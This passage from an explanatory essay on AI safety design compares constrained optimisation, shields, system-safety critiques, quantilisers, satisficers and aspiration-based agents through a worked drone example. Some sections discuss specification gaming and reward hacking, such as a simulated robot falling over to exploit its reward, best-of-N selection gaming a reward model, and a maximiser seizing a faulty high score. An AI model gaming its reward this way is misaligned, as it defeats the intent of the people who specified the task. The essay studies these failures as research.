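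Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already aligns systems partly to standards rather than to personal preferences. Annotators usually judge replies by standards such as harmlessness, not by what they would want as users, and the system learns an approximation of those standards from their comparisons. In Safe RLHF, for example, an annotator who would personally welcome a detailed answer about financial crime still had to label it unsafe, because financial crime was one of the listed risks.

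This changes what the ratings mean and who is responsible for them. It is natural to ask whether the annotators are a representative sample if their ratings express preferences, but if the ratings express a standard, people can also ask who wrote it and whether the annotators applied it correctly. In that case, a company's choice of risk categories may matter more than the number of annotators.

Ratings of single replies can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Ten replies that each pass as harmless could together encourage someone's delusion. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue that one cannot meaningfully separate a chatbot's reply from the exchange around it, and that conversations may influence users long afterwards. Developers retrain their models after release, partly in response to how people use them, so the process that produces the ratings changes too.

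Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is compatible with optimisation, since a developer could accept all of it and still train a reward model on role-specific standards and maximise its output. The learned standard would then be a proxy, with the same weaknesses under optimisation pressure as any other. To avoid this, the developer would also have to change how the system uses the standard, for instance by making it a condition that every action must meet.

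### Accidents between working parts

Even a well-chosen constraint on a drone applies only to the drone. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, treats safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts of a system, including people and organisations, interact. On this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as specified, so showing that one part meets its constraint does not show that the system is safe.

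Suppose two delivery companies equip their drones with correct shields that use the same hospital roof as an emergency landing site. When a storm disrupts the position signal, drones from both companies head for the roof and collide. Each shield followed its rule, but neither company knew about the other's plan. The constraint also doesn't limit the number of flights, which a manager decides. A limit of 0.04 collisions per flight allows an average of 4 collisions a day at 100 flights a day, and 40 at 1,000.

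*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Dobbe, applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One lesson is that reliable components are not enough for safety, and designers should look for hazards at the level of the whole system. Another is that operator error results from the operator's environment. A third is that probabilistic methods do not provide safety guarantees. The theorems about confidence intervals give guarantees only under the assumption that the data represent the conditions of use, and a log from days without the crane does not represent them.

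In the off-switch game, the drone's incentive to consult its operator depends on staffing, because her error rate depends on her working conditions. Asking her about the hospital ward is worthwhile only if she is wrong in less than 42% of cases. If she has to approve 600 flights in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each. Sarma describes how such quotas can reduce professionals to checking whether an output looks right, and cites evidence that people monitor a system less carefully as it becomes more reliable.

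The language of AI safety can hide such causes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe start from an influential definition by Amodei and colleagues that an accident occurs when a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. That earlier work sorts problems by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe match three of its problems with real cases to look for what the framework misses. The collision on the hospital roof would be hard to classify this way, because no single designer had an objective that covered both fleets. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe welcomed the report's mention of system safety but criticised the technical understanding of safety that dominates the field.

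A defender of constrained optimisation can reply that the designer drew the boundary too narrowly. A CMDP could include both fleets, with collisions counted per day and the landing site treated as a shared resource. Leveson's own account is also closer to constrained control than her followers' criticism of technical methods might suggest. In a passage that Dobbe and colleagues quote, she and a co-author describe safety as a control problem whose goal is "to enforce the safety constraints". The disagreement is then about where the constraints apply and who enforces them.

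This reply works for the landing site, which engineers can model. It is less convincing when the risk comes from a manager who raises quotas or a regulator that loses staff, because nobody has transition probabilities for these events. A designer could include them as worst cases, but a shield built on worst-case assumptions about every person involved would keep the drone on the ground. Audits, incident reports and clear responsibilities have to cover the risks that cannot be modelled.

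Safety engineers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines such an argument for reinforcement learning and identifies the choice of reward and cost as critical. For the drone, a proof that the policy stays within 0.04 would support one step of the argument. The company would also have to argue that 0.04 is acceptable, that the flight log is representative, and that someone will notice if conditions change.

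### What the critics keep

Most of these critics retain some optimisation. Jahn and colleagues keep an optimiser as their decision module. Optimisation is one of the four stages that Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz describe. Sarma recommends using optimisers as instruments and having people independently verify their consequential outputs. Sarma leaves open whether anyone could build an artificial system governed by norms, and how much control people would lose over it.

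Critics object to letting the optimiser make the final decision, and shields already address part of this objection. Because a shield keeps the safety rule separate from the reward, an auditor can examine the rule without understanding the neural network, and engineers can retrain the network without changing the rule. For the hot-water tank, the rule about the valve fits on one line. A plain CMDP offers less separation, because the limit is explicit but the trained policy mixes reward and cost.

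Separating the cost from the reward makes a system easier to contest only if people can also understand the cost, so the defence is weakest where the cost is learned. Safe RLHF sets a single numerical limit, but applies it to the scores of a neural network. Residents who can argue about a collision rate of 0.04 can hardly argue about an average score of −3 from a model whose scores nobody can explain.

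Critics who want to remove the optimiser altogether have a harder task, because they must explain how a system with no objective to maximise would choose among permissible actions. Norms and constraints usually leave several such actions, as when the AI therapist could either report the risk or respect the patient's wish.

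## Agents that do not maximise

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described a way to choose without maximising, which he called satisficing. A person looking for an apartment, for example, usually takes one that is good enough without viewing every apartment in the city. Researchers have since proposed agents that copy only the better actions of a trusted agent, or that aim at a target instead of trying to exceed it.

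### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches its aspiration level. If the drone's operator sets the level at 6, both routes qualify, so the drone may take the short one, which has a collision probability of 0.10.

Choosing at random among the acceptable options can still be dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 possible flight plans are dangerous and that 100 are fast enough to reach the aspiration level. If the dangerous plans are also the fast ones, all 20 may be among those 100. A random choice among the 100 would then be dangerous 20% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice among all 1,000.

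Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a satisficing rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The rule gives option i the value

$$I_i=\rho_i\,(\bar r_i-S),$$

where ρ_i is the option's share of past trials, r̄_i its average reward so far and S the aspiration level. The agent takes the option with the highest value. If no option has reached the level, all the values are negative, and options with few trials come closest to zero, so the agent explores. If the level is unattainable, the exploration never settles. With S = 12, for example, the drone would end up taking the short route on three flights in four, because its shortfall there is 2 and on the long route 6. The collision probability would be 0.078.

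If a satisficing agent's acceptance level lies between the values of the best and second-best options, only the best is acceptable, and satisficing becomes the same as maximising.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024) used an aspiration level to control exploration in deep reinforcement learning. Their method matched or exceeded the returns of standard methods on a motion-control task and a navigation task. This suggests that aiming at a target need not reduce performance, but the researchers did not compare the methods' safety.

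### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more cautious form of satisficing, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted agent, such as a human pilot, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions whose base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted agent, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that agent might take.

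The kept probabilities add up to q, so the quantiliser divides them by q to make them add up to 1. No action's probability Q(a) can therefore exceed D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the pilot causes a disaster with probability 1 in 10,000 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser does so with probability at most 1 in 100. The bound holds even if the utility function does not account for the disaster. The probability reaches 1 in 100 when every disastrous action is in the top 1% by utility.

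Taylor also proved that quantilisers are the best strategies with this guarantee. A designer who knows only the average harm under D must allow for the possibility that a single action causes all of it. A strategy can therefore guarantee the factor 1/q only if it takes each action a with probability at most D(a)/q. A quantiliser achieves the highest expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

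Quantilisers cap the probability of each action, unlike the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point in RLHF. *Explained simply quantilizers* makes this comparison and describes the optimality theorem as the important part of Taylor's work. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a Kullback-Leibler divergence from its base of ln 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could take an action about 57% of the time even if its base probability is 1 in 10,000.

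Drawing N replies from a language model and returning the one with the highest reward similarly caps how likely any reply is to be returned. A reply a with base probability D(a) appears among the N draws with probability at most N·D(a), so N corresponds to 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method is open to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical replies, and adds a penalty for replies whose reward is uncertain.

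The guarantee fails if the utility function can also miss large benefits. Suppose the pilots' rare disasters are offset by equally rare flights that save a life, so that the average hidden effect is zero. A quantiliser might keep the disasters and drop the rescues. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

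Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the written reward differed from the true one. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over. The quantilisers were networks that imitated the best-scoring share of human demonstrations. They earned a higher true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks, but a quantiliser did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01. The quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on a car stuck between two hills and on a pinball game, even though pinball was the only task to which the theorem applied. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

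### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. Nobody can write down the probabilities of all the things a sensible person might do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore suggests training a generative model on human actions. Errors in that model affect the bound on the quantiliser's chance of disaster. If the model produces disastrous actions at a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the bound at q = 0.01 rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

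The base distribution also limits what a quantiliser can achieve. A task that people accomplish once in a million attempts needs a q of about one in a million. With a base risk of 1 in 10,000, the bound on the quantiliser's risk is then above 1, so it excludes nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limits on the amount of optimisation are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict an agent's planning even where it would do no harm.

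If harm adds up over separate choices, the total is still at most 1/q times the base total. The guarantee is weaker when a harm requires several unusual actions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires three, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. The pilot takes all three with a probability of one in a million. If each action makes up the top 1% at its step, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 is certain to take all three, which multiplies the probability of disaster by 100³ rather than 100.

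A designer can avoid this by applying q once, to plans for the whole run. But searching all such plans soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time method for repeated choices that uses a penalty term in the reward. It generalises quantilising in repeated games under the assumption that costs are independent, so it does not deal with every harm that builds up across steps.

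### Aiming at a target

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) propose agents that track several quantities without assuming that more of any of them is better. The user specifies a set of acceptable values, called the aspiration set, and the agent must keep the expected totals within it. For instance, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money.

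In a single-quantity example from *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It takes a bus that has a 2/3 chance of reaching the market in time, and otherwise it comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so its expected total when it takes the bus can be anything from 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up this range. The robot then sets a new target a quarter of the way up the range of whichever state it reaches. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so the new target is 3.75, which the robot meets on average by buying six apples with a probability of 1/4 and three otherwise. If it misses the market, the target is 0. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

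In general, if E(s,a) is the target after choosing action a in state s, the target in the next state s′ is

$$E(s')=V_{\min}(s')+\lambda\,\big[V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{E(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}.$$

Here V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest expected totals achievable from s′, and Q_min and Q_max are those achievable after action a. Averaging V_min and V_max over the next states and adding what the action itself adds gives exactly Q_min and Q_max, so the new targets average out to the old one. The proof requires a correct model, a target within the achievable range and an environment in which no state occurs twice.

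With several quantities, the range becomes a many-sided shape. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler shape inside it, a triangle for two quantities, whose corners are the expected totals of a few reference policies. The agent moves the aspiration set to the matching position in the next state's triangle and shrinks it if it does not fit. In each state, the agent picks one action freely and one more for each corner, to pull the average back toward that corner. It then chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals inside the set and make the free choice as likely as possible.

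Safety criteria guide the free choice. The agent can prefer actions that keep the variance of the totals low, or that resemble a default policy learned from people. Another criterion is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned. The calculation works backwards from the end of the run:

$$H(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

H(s,a) is the average, over the next states s′, of H(s′) − ln P(s′|s,a). If every action leads with certainty to a different result, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. The measure ignores whether those futures are harmful, so an agent guided by it could choose a narrow passage, with few ways to turn, over an open field. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria outright. They suggest making actions less likely the worse they score, because pushing a safety score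 to its extreme can also go wrong.

The tests so far are small. One is a single illustrated ten-step run on a grid of 25 cells. The other used 1,000 random decision trees for each number of quantities from one to eight and showed that the search for reference policies needed few attempts. Neither measured whether the safety criteria reduce harm. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, agents that learned without a model showed promise on simple repeated choices but fell short in more complex environments.

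Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since moved closer to maximisation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a system that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. In state s, it chooses action a with probability proportional to (−Q(s,a))^(−β), where Q(s,a) is the action's score, which is negative, and β is finite. With β = 5, an action scoring −1 is 32 times as likely as one scoring −2. The system would always pick the best action only if β were infinite.

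*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a measure of an individual's power from axioms. These lead to raising the person's probability of reaching each goal to an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, certainty of reaching one goal counts as 1, while a 50% chance of reaching each of two goals counts as 0.5. These designs weaken the optimisation, but they reintroduce a function of the world that the system tries to increase.

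### The drone with an aspiration of 7

Suppose the drone may take the short route, take the long route or stay at the depot, and the operator wants an expected return of 7. Taking the short route on 25% of days and the long route on the rest achieves this, with a collision probability of 0.0325. Taking the short route on 70% of days and staying at the depot on the rest also achieves it, but with a collision probability of 0.07. Every mixture of these two policies also has an expected return of 7.

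Suppose that pilots have stayed at the depot 10% of the time, taken the long route 80% of the time and taken the short route 10% of the time. A quantiliser with a q of 0.4 then gets a return of 7.

| Design | Share of short flights | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, return of at least 7 | 25% to 100% | 0.0325 to 0.10 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.4 | 25% | 0.0325 |
| Aspiration of exactly 7 | 25% to 70% | 0.0325 to 0.07 |
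| Aspiration of at least 7, with collisions at most 0.04 | 25% to 34% | 0.0325 to 0.04 |

The quantiliser does well because these pilots were careful. Had they taken the short route 40% of the time, it would take nothing else.

Tossing a weighted coin between the policies with the highest and lowest returns is a crude method, and it produces the riskiest mix with an expected return of exactly 7. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2* gives the example of an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature, which could use this method to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A preference for low variance would steer the drone away from the riskiest mix, since the variance of the return is 3 for the mix of long and short flights and 21 for the mix with the depot. But low variance in the return doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. A third route that always returned 7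 would have zero variance even if the drone crashed half the time.

The operator can reliably rule out the dangerous mixes only by making collisions one of the quantities. The aspiration is then a constrained MDP without an objective. It has the same weakness as other limits on an average, and it protects against an unlisted harm, such as noise, no better than a cost limit does.

### Describing and searching

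*[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* acknowledges that an observer can still describe all these agents as maximising something. It therefore defines a maximiser by how it works, as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest expected value.

These agents behave differently when the options change. Suppose a fault in the scoring software gives a new, dangerous route a reward of 1,000. An agent that maximises expected return takes it on every flight. An agent that aims for an average of exactly 7 can take it on at most 0.7% of days, because taking it more often would raise the average above 7. A quantiliser with q = 0.4 takes it on at most 0.25% of flights if pilots take it on one flight in a thousand. A satisficer might take it on every flight or on none.

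By this test, Shinriki and colleagues' rule is closer to a maximiser than its name suggests, because it searches for the highest value of a function that still rises with reward. With S = 7, after 99 short flights and one on the faulty route, the short route has a value of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 and the faulty one 0.01 × 993 = 9.93, so the drone switches to the faulty route.

The other designs also keep some optimisation. A quantiliser solves a linear programme with a cap on each action instead of a cost limit. An aspiration-based agent calculates the maximising and minimising policies to find which totals are possible. In some cases, the basic algorithm takes an action that falls short of the target, then follows the maximising policy for the rest of the run. The informal introduction rules out maximising a function of the state of the world, but allows maximising functions of the policy, such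 as its randomness. This is a narrower claim than avoiding optimisation altogether, but it does address the danger in the faulty-score example.

It also requires engineers to write the decision rule by hand, instead of having the system learn it in training. This excludes systems whose whole policy is one large neural network, such as today's language models.

An agent that does not maximise may still cause something else to maximise. MIRI notes that building a maximiser can be an effective way to satisfice. A quantiliser would rarely build one if the people it imitates rarely do, whereas the aspiration project leaves the problem for later. None of these designs includes the separate stopping mechanism that Sarma asks for, but an engineer could add a shield to any of them.
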